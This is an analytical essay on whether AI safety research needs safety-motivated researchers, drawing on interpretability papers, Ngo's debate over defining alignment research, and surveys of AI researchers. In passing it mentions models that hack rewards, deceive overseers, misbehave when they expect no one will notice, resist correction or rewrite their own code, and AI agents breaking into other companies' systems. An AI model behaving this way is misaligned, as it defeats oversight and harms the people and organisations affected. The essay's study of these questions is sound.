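# Whether AI safety work requires safety-motivated researchers

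## What is a safety motive, and what would it mean to require one?

AI safety research is research that reduces harm from artificial intelligence systems. Researchers in universities, non-profit institutes and the companies that build the systems do it for different reasons. Some came to the subject because they fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Others enjoy the puzzles or do the work because it is part of their job. People in the field disagree about whether these motives matter. If only people who set out to make AI safer can do so, funders and companies need to find them and give them influence. But if curiosity, product goals, professional duty and pay produce the same results, funders and companies can hire more widely and worry less about what their staff believe.

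Two papers from January 2023 make the question concrete. Each describes a small neural network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights that training adjusts, rather than from rules a programmer writes.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 30% of all possible sums modulo 113. The network first memorised its examples and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on sums it had never seen rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump called grokking. The team then analysed the trained network and found that it represents each number as a rotation around a circle. For inputs a and b, it computes sines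 and cosines at five frequencies w, combines them using the identity cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)), which peaks at the correct answer. With one frequency, the correct answer scores only slightly higher than some others, but with five, the waves reinforce one another at the correct answer and mostly cancel elsewhere. Deleting those five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while deleting the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

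*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) uses a simpler, two-layer network and gives a formula for weights that solve the problem. These weights are also periodic, and their waves also reinforce each other at the correct sum. Ordinary training finds nearly the same weights.

The papers give quite different reasons for their research. Nanda and colleagues start from the risk that new behaviour can appear abruptly as models grow, such as reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in how its designers measure success. They wanted measurements that change smoothly before the abrupt change, so that people could see it coming. Gromov, a physicist at the University of Maryland and Meta AI, wanted a setting simple enough to solve exactly, and he gives scientific reasons but no safety ones. But he also ends up with a measurement, borrowed from the physics of localisation,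 that rises from the start of training and speeds up around the jump.

Gromov cites an earlier write-up of Nanda's result, so the two didn't reach their results independently. But the mathematics doesn't depend on why anyone wanted it, and others can check it. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric method in a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images.

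The earlier write-up, Nanda and Lieberum's *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022), also weakens the contrast, because by Nanda's own account the safety half of the pair began in curiosity too. He writes that his ultimate goal is research relevant to aligning powerful future AI systems. He then adds in brackets that the "true reason" for the project was that he was on holiday and "got extremely nerd-sniped" (a puzzle had hooked him), and that the rest is "post-hoc reasoning".

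### The kinds of research

Alignment research is the part of safety research on whether an AI system pursues the goals its developers or users intend. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more tasks or do them better. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. Nanda and colleagues work on mechanistic interpretability, which aims to identify the parts of a network and the computations they carry out.

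Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of which outputs are better. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) explain in *What Is AI Safety?* that it works because, on complex language tasks, people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one. RLHF is also a good example of how hard it is to separate safety work from capabilities work. Ngo (2024) points out in *Defining alignment research* that it makes language models both more obedient and better at carrying out tasks coherently. A capability spillover is a gain like this in what AI systems can do that comes from work meant to make them safer.

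Alignment researchers argued at length in 2024 about whether the definition of safety research should include the researcher's aim, and the question is still in dispute. Harding and Kirk-Giannini include an aim in their definition, counting a project as safety research if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This makes the claim that safety research needs people who aim at safety nearly true by definition, though not entirely, because an employer can give a project an aim that the person doing it doesn't share. If safety research is defined by its effects instead, whether it needs such people is an empirical question.

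### Five motives

A safety motive is a researcher's own wish to prevent serious harm from AI, strong enough to affect what they work on or how they do it. The definition requires that effect because nearly everyone would prefer that AI not hurt people, and a preference that doesn't affect the research can't explain anything about it.

A safety motive can be a fear of catastrophes such as AI-assisted terrorism, autonomous warfare, or systems that pursue their own goals against human interests. It can also be a concern about present harms such as biased decisions, invasions of privacy, misinformation and lost livelihoods. These motives can lead people to work on different problems. Someone who fears losing control of an autonomous system may study whether models deceive their overseers, while someone angry about unfair hiring software will probably audit it.

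A researcher can be curious about a model without having any harm in mind. Professional duty is easier to mistake for a safety motive because it can lead to the same behaviour. An engineer may test a model thoroughly because that is what a competent engineer does, and would take the same care over a payroll system. Money or reputation can also motivate researchers, and can steer a whole field without anyone deciding that it should. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes humans as natural mimics who copy the people they see succeeding. The essay also suggests that commercial incentives may channel idealistic researchers towards the kinds of safety work that companies can reuse to build better products.

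Most people have several of these motives at once, and Nanda, who has been unusually frank, is again a convenient example. He had an alignment goal and a puzzle he couldn't leave alone. He also had a grant, and had just left the AI company Anthropic, where he had learned his methods on the interpretability team. Reviewing the post later, he wrote that the work had turned out substantially good for his career, reputation and influence. This doesn't show that he did the work for those benefits, though anyone who starts a similar project now can foresee them. Curiosity may have started the project, but the result also depended on skills he had learned at Anthropic, which had its own reasons for paying people to do interpretability.

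Researchers' statements about their motives are weak evidence of what moves them, partly because what they say depends on the venue. Readers of the Alignment Forum, where Nanda posted, expect to hear how a result bears on alignment, and readers of a physics-flavoured machine learning paper don't, so Gromov's silence about safety tells us very little about what he privately cares about. Researchers also have a personal stake in what they say, and *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* warns that they are biased towards speaking well of their field, colleagues and possible employers. The same work can often be described in two ways as well. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* asks how much enthusiasm would survive if researchers swapped the story "I'm working on pure alignment research to save the world" for one in which companies turn their tools into products. An observer can only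 guess at motives, but there is better evidence in choices where the motives conflict, such as when somebody gives up an elegant problem for a dull one that seems more dangerous, or takes a lower salary to work on it.

### Four claims

People who say that safety work requires safety-motivated people may mean any of four things. They may mean that the motive is necessary

(a) for a single useful result;

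(b) for a field to choose the right problems;

(c) for a company to use the results when they cost it something;

(d) for staff to object when the company acts badly.

Claim (a) is the strongest and the easiest to test, since it would be refuted by one clear case of a result that makes AI safer from someone who had no wish to make AI safer. Gromov's paper comes close but isn't decisive, because it followed Nanda's, Gromov's private motives are unknown, and the finding may not be very useful for safety. When a reader praised the 2022 post as some of the most significant alignment work of recent years, Nanda replied that he wouldn't put it in that class. For (a) to be true, the research would have to require something that only a worried person does, perhaps continuing to look for a failure after the first reassuring test. Even if (a) were true, the other three claims could be false, because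 funders could pick the problems, regulators could require companies to use the results, and a professional code could require staff to report misconduct.

Counterexamples to (a) don't refute (b), however many there are. Even if any able researcher could do each piece of the work, researchers might collectively do the wrong mix of work, because people who follow their curiosity or their pay crowd into interesting or lucrative problems. Ngo gives a reason to expect this. Most machine learning research improves average performance, while alignment researchers mainly want to prevent rare but serious failures. He compares this with computer security, where highly secure systems seldom get built unless security is some team's main priority. However, the comparison supports a weaker claim than (b), since a manager can assign a team its priority and the team's members may care only about doing the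 job well. One test is whether people with no particular concern about AI take up a neglected, unglamorous problem when a funder offers money for it, and do it well. If they do, the researchers don't need a safety motive, though the funder may.

For (c), suppose a test reliably catches a model deceiving its users but delays every release by three months. Curious academics invented it, a government grant programme chose the problem, and no law requires anyone to run it. If only executives who fear the harm would accept the delay, then (c) is true although (a) and (b) are false. Staff might still protest if the company skipped the test, only because it had promised customers to run it, so (d) could be false as well. Decisions where safety conflicted with revenue are evidence about (c), provided one can rule out other reasons for caution, such as lawsuits, nervous customers and regulators. A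 fix that customers wanted anyway is almost no evidence about (c).

An employee can object to a dishonest contract without holding any view about AI, so (d) looks weak for misconduct that any honest person would recognize. It looks stronger for misconduct that only a worried person would notice. Suppose a company quietly narrows its test for a danger that nobody has yet observed, breaking no law or promise. Perhaps only someone who takes that danger seriously would see anything wrong, let alone risk a job over it. This could be true even where curiosity and grants keep the research sound and an insurer forces the company to adopt the findings. To judge (d), one would want to know who spoke up, what happened to them as a result, and what reasons they gave at the time, and also which colleagues shared their concerns but kept quiet, though those people are much harder to find.

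Claim (a) is about the individual researcher, (b) is about whoever sets the agenda, (c) is about executives, and (d) is about employees. In practice, the claims affect one another. For example, a company that discovers it can staff its safety team entirely with people who enjoy puzzles has learned something about (a), but it may find out about (d) only when it does something wrong and no employee complains.

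### Necessary, sufficient, or helpful on average

According to all four claims, a safety motive is necessary, meaning that the good outcome doesn't happen without it. The motive would be sufficient if the good outcome followed whenever people had it. Hardly anyone defends that outright, and the spillover from RLHF is one reason to doubt it. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* argues that a safety researcher who joins DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic does harm in expectation, partly because techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help turn them into products. It doesn't measure that harm, but pointing to the researcher's sincere motives isn't enough to rebut its argument.

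A more modest claim than necessity or sufficiency is that a safety motive helps on average. Smoking is neither necessary nor sufficient for lung cancer, but it greatly raises the risk. Similarly, a group of safety-motivated researchers might reduce harm more than an equally able group without the motive, even if some of its members achieve nothing and some outsiders achieve a lot. For certain kinds of work, the motive could also make researchers less effective on average. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* raises the concern that a mood of urgency and overwhelming importance distorts thinking and makes it harder for people to change their minds. It describes a safety researcher who had become fairly sure that alignment would be solved by default, and whose acquaintances told him to keep working for the sake of the remaining 1%.

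To test a claim about how motive affects the average quality of safety work, one would compare researchers who differ in motive but have similar skill, budgets and access to models, and have judges rate their work without knowing who produced it. Otherwise any difference might come from training or employer, since people who fear AI catastrophe tend to learn from and work with others who fear it. A non-exhaustive literature search found no such study. The closest matches were surveys. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) asked researchers in AI safety and ethics about their methods, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) compared the beliefs of safety researchers, academics and people in industry. Neither compares the quality of work by people with different motives.

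That leaves case histories. One good case can refute the claim that a safety motive is necessary, but even many cases can't show what is true on average, because the cases people remember and write up are rarely typical.

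## Should safety research be defined by the researcher's aim?

Anyone who collects case histories must first decide which work counts as safety research, and researchers disagree about that. In August 2024, Richard Ngo posted *Defining alignment research*, which defines alignment research by its content, meaning what the research studies and how. Ngo is now an independent researcher and used to forecast AI capabilities and risks on OpenAI's governance team, according to the notes for his interview on the podcast Manifold. Readers argued with him in the comments, and one wanted to define alignment research by the researcher's goal. Ngo begins the post by explaining why he thinks it doesn't work to define alignment research by its effects, as whatever makes AI more aligned, which is probably the definition most people would start with.

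### Sorting research by its effects

Ngo accepts describing AI systems as aligned or capable, but he thinks using the same two words to classify research causes problems. He gives three reasons.

One problem with defining safety research by the researcher's aim is that nobody can reliably predict where research will lead. Early physicists studied the motions of the stars and found laws that also govern objects on Earth, and Darwin's work on barnacles and finches led to principles that cover all life. Ngo expects a big breakthrough in understanding neural networks to be just as widely useful. Research aimed at alignment already has mixed uses. Scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise models that know more than they do, can catch misbehaviour, but it will probably also help companies produce good training data once unaided humans can no longer label a model's outputs correctly.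 The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early organisation in the field, kept its theoretical work secret because it thought the work might make AI more capable.

Even with perfect foresight, alignment researchers wouldn't agree on which effects are good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks alignment is extremely hard, considers most existing research useless or harmful. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, has defended research on it and on agents built from language models. The two could agree on every fact about a project and still disagree about whether it counts as safety research.

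Ngo also points out that most machine learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities research. A team that gets a model to read X-rays more accurately has improved one narrow skill, and the gain is unlikely to spread to other tasks. Ngo calls this applications research. Because there is so much of it, he considers popular comparisons of the numbers of alignment and capabilities researchers very misleading.

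Research is hard to sort in advance because its effects are unpredictable, but this matters much less to someone looking back ten years later. People would still disagree then about which effects are good, so that disagreement is the more serious problem. It is a problem for Ngo too, since nobody can choose criteria for good alignment research without some view of which dangers are real.

Researchers who judge their own work by its effects are also tempted to judge it favorably. A comment under *A note about differential technological development* discusses people who argue that their work advances capabilities but advances alignment more. Most of the ways such work might help alignment haven't happened yet, so people can argue for almost any conclusion about it. The commenter expects them to conclude that their own work does more good than harm.

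### Ngo's definition by content

Ngo therefore looks for observable features of the research itself that tend to go with usefulness against misalignment. The first of his two features is a focus on worst-case behaviour, meaning rare but serious failures. Such failures may occur mainly when a model predicts that nobody will notice, which makes them hard to collect and study. Testers can attack a model to provoke bad behaviour, but they find only the failures they are skilled enough to provoke. Mathematical proofs of safety would be more thorough, but researchers would need major breakthroughs just to state most of the properties they want to prove.

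Ngo's other criterion is the study of cognition rather than behaviour, a distinction he takes from the history of psychology. In the mid-twentieth century, behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner held that science could describe what people and animals do but not what goes on in their minds. Skinner treated language as a set of responses to stimuli, and Noam Chomsky objected that this couldn't explain how people handle the enormous range of sentences they have never heard before. Ngo thinks most machine learning researchers are behaviourists about AI, in that they study how training data determines what a model does and assume the model follows a set of rules of thumb unless shown otherwise. He accepts this approach for narrow tasks, but argues that when a model behaves consistently across many different tasks, its behaviour becomes hard to predict without knowing what is going on inside it.

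He rejects a broader criterion that would include any attempt to understand deep learning scientifically. Research on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training, can be good science, but he expects most of it to produce better optimisers and reveal little about trained models.

Putting the two criteria together gives Ngo a table, in which "pessimistic-case" is a halfway stage between average and worst:

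| | Average-case | Pessimistic-case | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineering** | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| **Science of behaviour** | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| **Science of cognition** | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

Scaling means training larger models on more data. Adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail. AI control researchers look for ways to use a model safely even if it is working against them, and agent foundations researchers develop mathematical theories of what it means to have goals and act on them. Ngo defines alignment research as work near the bottom-right corner and capabilities research as work near the top-left, with a spectrum between them.

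A researcher's motive doesn't determine which field the work belongs to. Nanda's team and Gromov gave different reasons for their papers on modular addition, but both papers belong to mechanistic interpretability.

Ngo admits that his classification is subjective. He classes adversarial robustness as engineering because the best defences seem fairly hacky to him, even though researchers have done rigorous science on adversarial examples. A reader who reviewed the post found two further problems. Research on a model's internals can still be shallow if it reports only that changing some parameter improves performance. It is also unclear what "average-case" averages over, so the reviewer would rather distinguish methods that work only if engineers can repair the system after each failure from methods that have to work the first time.

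Being near the right corner also doesn't make research useful. The commenter who wanted to define alignment research by its goal didn't think it was particularly important to move people from scalable oversight to agent foundations, and thought it might even do harm. Ngo agreed and offered to add a note that feasibility should count as well. This is a substantial concession, because somebody still has to judge whether a project is likely to work, and they can't do that from the table.

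### The definition by aim

The commenter's own definition counts research as alignment research when its goals are "primarily about how to make AIs aligned", and as capabilities research when its goals are primarily about making AIs more capable. The commenter mainly wanted people to change what they work on. Some researchers think every day about how to design a training run that will produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's. The commenter would like them to assume that their colleagues will succeed, and to think instead about whether the resulting system would be aligned and how to make that more likely.

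Ngo objected that people should judge research itself and not the motives behind it. The commenter replied that motives are easier to judge than research, and less subjective, because people usually state them. Researchers can also judge their own motives more easily than the long-term impact of their work or its place in Ngo's table. Besides, the commenter was advising people on how to make the world better, not proposing a rule about which research to publish.

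Defining safety research by the researcher's aim works quite well as advice. Someone can choose between two projects by asking what each is for, without forecasting the next decade of AI. Stated motives are weak evidence when the speaker has an audience to please, but a person deciding privately what to work on has less reason to pretend. They can still be wrong about their own motives or have no clear answer. For example, it isn't obvious whether Nanda's main motive was his alignment goal or his curiosity.

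Ngo makes the same point about Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability. Ngo has talked to Olah and is confident that he cares about alignment. But Ngo can't tell whether Olah's motivation is 10% interest in neural networks and 90% concern for alignment or the other way round, and he doubts that the ratio is a meaningful thing to measure. He says it would be very odd if someone could read all of Olah's interpretability work and still not know whether Olah was an alignment researcher. Other commenters disagreed with Ngo about how much that work has helped. Ngo complains that with an unfamiliar author, he would have to look them up on Facebook to find out how close they are to the AI safety community.

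### Gatekeeping

The Facebook remark is half a joke, but Ngo's worry is serious. Funders give grants for alignment research, and people who count as alignment researchers get workshop invitations, career coaching and mentoring. He argues that if motive decides who counts, this support will go to people who profess the right beliefs. He thinks communities that admit people by belief become factional and lose interest in the truth. He adds that scientific breakthroughs have often come from people established scientists disliked.

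He also thinks that selecting researchers by motive would exclude the best ones. He reads the history of science as showing that intrinsic interest in a subject is one of the best predictors of who makes the most important breakthroughs, and he cites Darwin and Newton. He would therefore rather attract researchers by offering fascinating problems than by appealing to their conscience.

The history is the weaker half of Ngo's case. Two famous examples are too few to generalize from, and both men were trying to explain nature. Preventing rare failures is more like computer security, a comparison Ngo makes himself, but he gives no example of people driven by curiosity doing that work well. His argument about factions doesn't depend on history. If a grant depends on a belief that nobody can check, every applicant has a reason to profess it. Applicants can also tailor a proposal to Ngo's criteria,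 but a referee can read the proposal and check whether the methods would detect rare failures.

Ngo concedes that caring about alignment has historically correlated with choosing valuable research directions, such as mechanistic interpretability rather than shallower interpretability work. But he thinks people can get most of this benefit by directly favouring research that is principled, robust and generalisable. If he is right, a funder comparing two proposals with the same question and methods would gain almost nothing by learning that one came from somebody frightened of AI and the other from somebody who likes the mathematics.

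That seems right about the proposals, but motive may matter a year later, when the original idea has failed and each researcher has to choose another. The frightened one may look for a different way to reduce the danger, while the mathematician may follow whatever looks most intriguing. The funder can't predict these choices from the proposal, so knowing the applicant's motive might still help, though nobody in the exchange offered evidence on how much.

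The dispute became much narrower when the commenter agreed that nobody should award grants based on community membership or approved phrases. The commenter suggested that grantmakers should ask whether the proposed research seems useful for alignment and ignore the researcher's intentions. In practice, this is fairly close to Ngo's proposal. Ngo's criteria make most sense as evidence that research will be useful, and a funder who asks about usefulness needs evidence of some kind. They still disagree about whether a word can serve as advice to researchers without also becoming a test for grants. Ngo has reason to doubt that it can, because the people who fund alignment research use the same word.

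A label that decides who gets money can also sound like praise or blame. TW123, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, suspects that people who argue about alignment and capabilities are often asking "is x a good person for doing this research?" or whether x is just an employee at an AI company. If so, a better definition won't end the argument. Ngo still favors his definition. In a later comment, he wrote that he had referred back to the post a lot and still thought it underrated, because people who are unclear about what "alignment research" means get confused about what the field is trying to do.

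### The aim of the project

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini also define the field by aim, but they mean the project's aim, not the researcher's motive. Their definition covers AI safety as a whole, which is broader than alignment. They think a good definition should explain why very different kinds of work belong to one field and should help reduce harm.

Their definition can separate projects that use similar techniques. Suppose an algorithm has denied someone a loan. A researcher might develop explanations that let the applicant understand the decision and perhaps challenge it. This work falls outside AI safety if its aim is justice for the applicant rather than preventing harm. But engineers who want to explain the same algorithm so that they can stop it from causing further harm are doing AI safety work.

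Harding and Kirk-Giannini mainly argue against people who define AI safety more narrowly, limiting it either to catastrophes from future systems or to the methods of safety engineering. They want research on bias, privacy and misinformation to count too. They also raise a gatekeeping worry much like Ngo's. Two papers could report similar experiments on present-day models, and only one of them might present its results as lessons about more powerful future systems. The researchers who add that framing, they say, will be precisely those who already think AI safety is about future catastrophes. A funder who requires the framing is therefore selecting researchers for their beliefs.

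The same argument counts against Harding and Kirk-Giannini's own definition. Two papers could report similar experiments while only one mentions harm, which is roughly how Nanda's and Gromov's papers differ. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that setting research priorities by anything other than expected harm reduction is likely to be less effective. By that standard, a funder should back a project that is likely to reduce a lot of harm, even if nobody designed it to do so. Yet their definition would exclude that project from the field, and they insist that a field's boundaries affect who gets read and consulted. They resist a broader definition because they can't see what would unify the projects it covered. That is a reasonable concern when classifying research, but a funder should care more about whether the work helps.

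### Three test cases

The definitions differ most clearly on work where either the motive or the activity concerns safety, but not both. An academic might work out how a small neural network does arithmetic purely because she enjoys it. An engineer who fears AI catastrophe might help train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, so that alignment researchers can study it. A product team might discover that its hospital chatbot occasionally recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug, and fix the fault only because the hospital would otherwise cancel its contract.

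| What decides whether it counts | Curious academic | Safety-minded engineer | Product team |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's aim | No | Yes | No |
| The project's aim | Only if the project has a harm-reducing aim | Unclear | Yes |
| The content | Yes | No | Depends on the method |
| The effects | Depends on later uses | In dispute | Yes, if the fix works |

The commenter said that an academic who is purely interested in how neural networks work is doing basic science, which is neither alignment nor capabilities research. The commenter would still prefer that she switched to alignment, but felt less strongly about this than about people working on capabilities. This position is coherent, but it has an awkward result. If someone else later uses her method to expose a deceptive model, only that person will have done alignment research.

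Ngo offered the engineer as a counterexample to the commenter's definition. The engineer's goal seemed odd to Ngo, but he guessed that a chunk of Anthropic's scaling team, which trains its larger models, thinks this way. He pointed out that the definition would count their work as alignment research. The commenter answered Ngo's question about the curious researcher but not the one about the engineer. Ngo's table lists the engineer's work as scaling, in the corner furthest from alignment. The work's effects depend on what people learn from studying the model and on how far its release spurs competitors to build stronger ones, and the engineer has an obvious interest in being optimistic about both.

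Product teams do a good deal of work like the chatbot repair. *Alignment and capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that AI companies want aligned systems because they are more useful, and questions whether alignment is more neglected than capabilities. A commenter defines alignment as the AI trying to do what its designer intended it to try to do. On that definition, the chatbot may already have been aligned, since it could have been trying to help and simply got the dose wrong. Repairing it would then be safety work but not alignment work. Under Ngo's criteria, the classification depends on the method. If the team searches for every kind of question that triggers the error, it is working on worst-case behaviour. If it adds better medical texts to the training data and average accuracy goes up, it is doing applications research, even if the dangerous answers also stop.

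The engineer builds a more capable model to improve safety, while the product team makes its model safer to increase revenue. Anyone who defines safety research by its aim therefore has to say whether the immediate or the final purpose counts. If the final purpose counts, the engineer's work is safety research and the product team's isn't, and if the immediate purpose counts, the reverse is true. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition most naturally refers to the immediate purpose, while the commenter's concern with what people wake up thinking about suggests the final one.

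The product team is the more important case for deciding whether safety work needs safety-motivated people. Its members may have saved lives while wanting only to keep a customer. But if safety research is defined by the researcher's final purpose, their work doesn't count as safety research, so it can't be a counterexample.

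## Who does AI safety research, and what moves them?

Nobody knows how much safety research comes from people like that product team, who reduce harm without a safety motive. Researchers have counted papers, traced co-authors, and surveyed thousands of machine learning researchers about their worries. Most of this evidence covers topics and opinions, so it shows motives only indirectly.

### What the papers are about

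Many people associate AI safety with the fear that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) checked how well this association fits the published research. They searched two large indexes of academic papers for work on AI that mentioned safety, robustness or alignment, and followed citations from 11 influential papers. The search ended on 1 November 2023 and found 2,783 papers, of which they kept 383.

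They sorted these papers into eight groups by the risk each addressed. The largest group deals with noise and outliers, such as an image classifier that fails on corrupted pictures or learns from wrongly labelled ones. The next largest deals with the difficulty of monitoring AI systems, including seeing inside them. The smallest group covers "undesirable behavior", such as agents that rewrite their own code or resist correction, and includes the papers that discuss extinction directly.

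Most published safety research, then, is about fairly ordinary reliability. But the review doesn't show whether people without a safety motive do such research, because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded any paper whose stated motivation didn't include a clear need for safe AI. They would have excluded Gromov's paper on modular addition, which gives no safety reason. The review supports a weaker conclusion, that plenty of people probably write safety papers without worrying about extinction.

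The proportions also depend on which work is counted. The review leaves out online forums and most preprints, where researchers who worry about extinction often publish, so it probably understates their share. Its search terms included "robust", which brought in a lot of work that Ngo would call average-case. His definition of alignment research would exclude much of the largest group.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also noticed that stated motives changed over time. Earlier papers on training agents in simulation were mostly about technical problems in reinforcement learning, while in recent ones researchers write explicitly about matching a machine's goals to human ones. People with different concerns may have entered the field, or the same people may have learned to describe similar work in a new way. The second explanation would be a reason to distrust any count based on how researchers describe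 their own papers.

### Two camps

People who worry about AI don't all work together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied the split between AI safety, which they associate with powerful future systems and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe), and AI ethics, which they associate with bias and other present harms. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to check the matches, which left 6,442 papers. They classed papers that matched only safety terms as pure safety and papers that matched only ethics terms as pure ethics. Each group made up about 45% of the 6,442, and the remaining 9.5% were mixed.

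Roytburg and Miller then looked at who wrote papers with whom among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were within a single camp. With two camps of similar size, random pairing would give about half.

The 83.1% figure is hard to reconcile with Roytburg and Miller's finding that 51% of the same authors were mixed. The figure probably covers only two groups, safety and ethics researchers, with mixed authors either left out or assigned to a side. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and that 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations were with other ethics researchers. For every 100 ties between two safety researchers, these percentages imply about 36 ties between the two groups and 77 between two ethics researchers. That puts 177 of 213 ties within a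 group, or 83.1%, without counting any third group. Many mixed authors may lean heavily one way, since a single paper that uses terms from both lists is enough to make an author mixed, but the specialists are still more isolated than the field as a whole.

Roytburg and Miller trace the split partly to a dispute about priorities. Critics of safety research say that a focus on unlikely catastrophes takes money and attention from people whom AI already harms. Critics of ethics research say that engineers can't easily turn a demand for justice into a change to a model. Concern about present harms is also a safety motive, so the split is between two kinds of concern, and there is no comparison group of unconcerned researchers. The split fits the idea that people's worries affect which problems they choose. But a student who joins a fairness lab for its location will also write fairness papers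 with fairness researchers, and would look the same in the data as one who joined out of concern.

### What machine learning researchers say they want

Surveys cover many people who don't work on safety. The longest series began in 2016 with researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. That year, 47% of them said safety research should be prioritized more than it was.

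Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked researchers from the same two conferences a similar question in September and October 2019. They emailed 3,030 people, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. This time, 68% wanted AI safety to have a higher priority.

Opinion probably did shift, but the definition in the question changed too. In 2016, respondents read that safety research is "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" and not at improving capabilities. In 2019, they read that it makes AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what the operator intends. The definition had changed from what the field aims for to what its research achieves. Hardly any engineers oppose robust systems, so some of the 21-point rise may come from the wording. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that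 the different definitions may explain the difference.

AI Impacts, the research organisation behind the 2016 survey, has repeated it three times, and the answers have barely changed since 2019. *2022 AI expert survey results* reports that 69% of respondents wanted more priority for safety in 2022, and gives the 2016 figure as 49% rather than 47%. The Decoder reported a figure of 70% for the 2023 survey.

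AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. The figures here come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. Of these respondents, 72% wanted more or much more safety research. About half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, at 10% or higher. They disagreed about which pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years: 34% chose a faster one and 34% a slower one.

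A University College London survey gives a very different impression. It covered 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which appears to describe the same survey, reports that only 3% said they were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. More named malicious use (11%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%).

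Portfolio points out that the two results are compatible, because someone can think extinction reasonably likely and still worry more about something else day to day. The wording of the question also matters. AI Impacts asked for a probability, which prompts people to consider extinction even if it wasn't on their minds, while the London researchers let people name their own worry.

The most recent survey is much smaller. Cybernews, a news site, questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Close to 40% wanted slower progress on the most powerful models and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. All the respondents had published or contributed to AI papers, some of them preprints, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The survey followed weeks of news about resignations and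 AI agents breaking into other companies' systems, which may have affected who responded and how they answered.

These majorities don't show that most researchers are motivated by safety. A researcher can say that safety deserves much more attention and still work on something else, such as faster video compression. Zhang and colleagues came a little closer to measuring behaviour when they asked how familiar people were with AI safety. Only 15% chose "very familiar", which the questionnaire explained as having worked on the topic. That is far below 68%, even with a broad definition of safety.

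They also asked what people would do if their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets without a human decision. Of all respondents, 31% said they would resign or threaten to. Willingness to resign is closer to a safety motive because it involves giving something up, though saying you would resign is easier than doing it. The harm from such weapons is also easy to picture, and someone who would quit over them might not object to a slightly less thorough test of a chatbot.

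### Inside the companies

The surveys are weakest on the people who build the most capable models. AI Impacts thinks its latest sample probably under-represents them, because their employers publish less and less at the venues it draws names from. Zhang and colleagues found that respondents to their survey were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities. Most of what we know about motives inside AI companies comes from a few people who have worked there.

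The most useful account is Jacob Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022), which he wrote while working there. He estimated that about 100 of OpenAI's researchers worked on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. He thought a minority of employees across the company would name reducing existential risk from AI as their top reason for joining. Considerably more would name reducing risk of some kind, or another of the benevolent principles in OpenAI's charter. He thought existential risk mattered to a larger share of those who had joined for a safety role, but he didn't claim that it was the top reason for most of them. He also said that some employees had come to care about it only after they arrived.

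This is one insider's impression, and Hilton said he had no survey data. OpenAI's chief executive and chief technology officer had both reviewed a draft of the post. In March 2026 he added a warning that many of its claims were no longer true of OpenAI and that he no longer held many of its opinions. The post therefore describes the company in 2022, when it was far smaller. Still, if Hilton was roughly right, one of the leading places for alignment research at the time employed people with a wide range of motives. He believed that OpenAI needed researchers who understood the field well to do valuable alignment research. Employers can test for that understanding, which is different from fearing what happens if the field fails.

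Newer accounts are more dramatic and less systematic. Jacob Coxon, who spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain Their Case* quotes him as writing that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while at Anthropic "the stakes are well-understood". These remarks describe what his colleagues understood, which may have had little to do with why they took the job, and they come from someone who had just left in protest.

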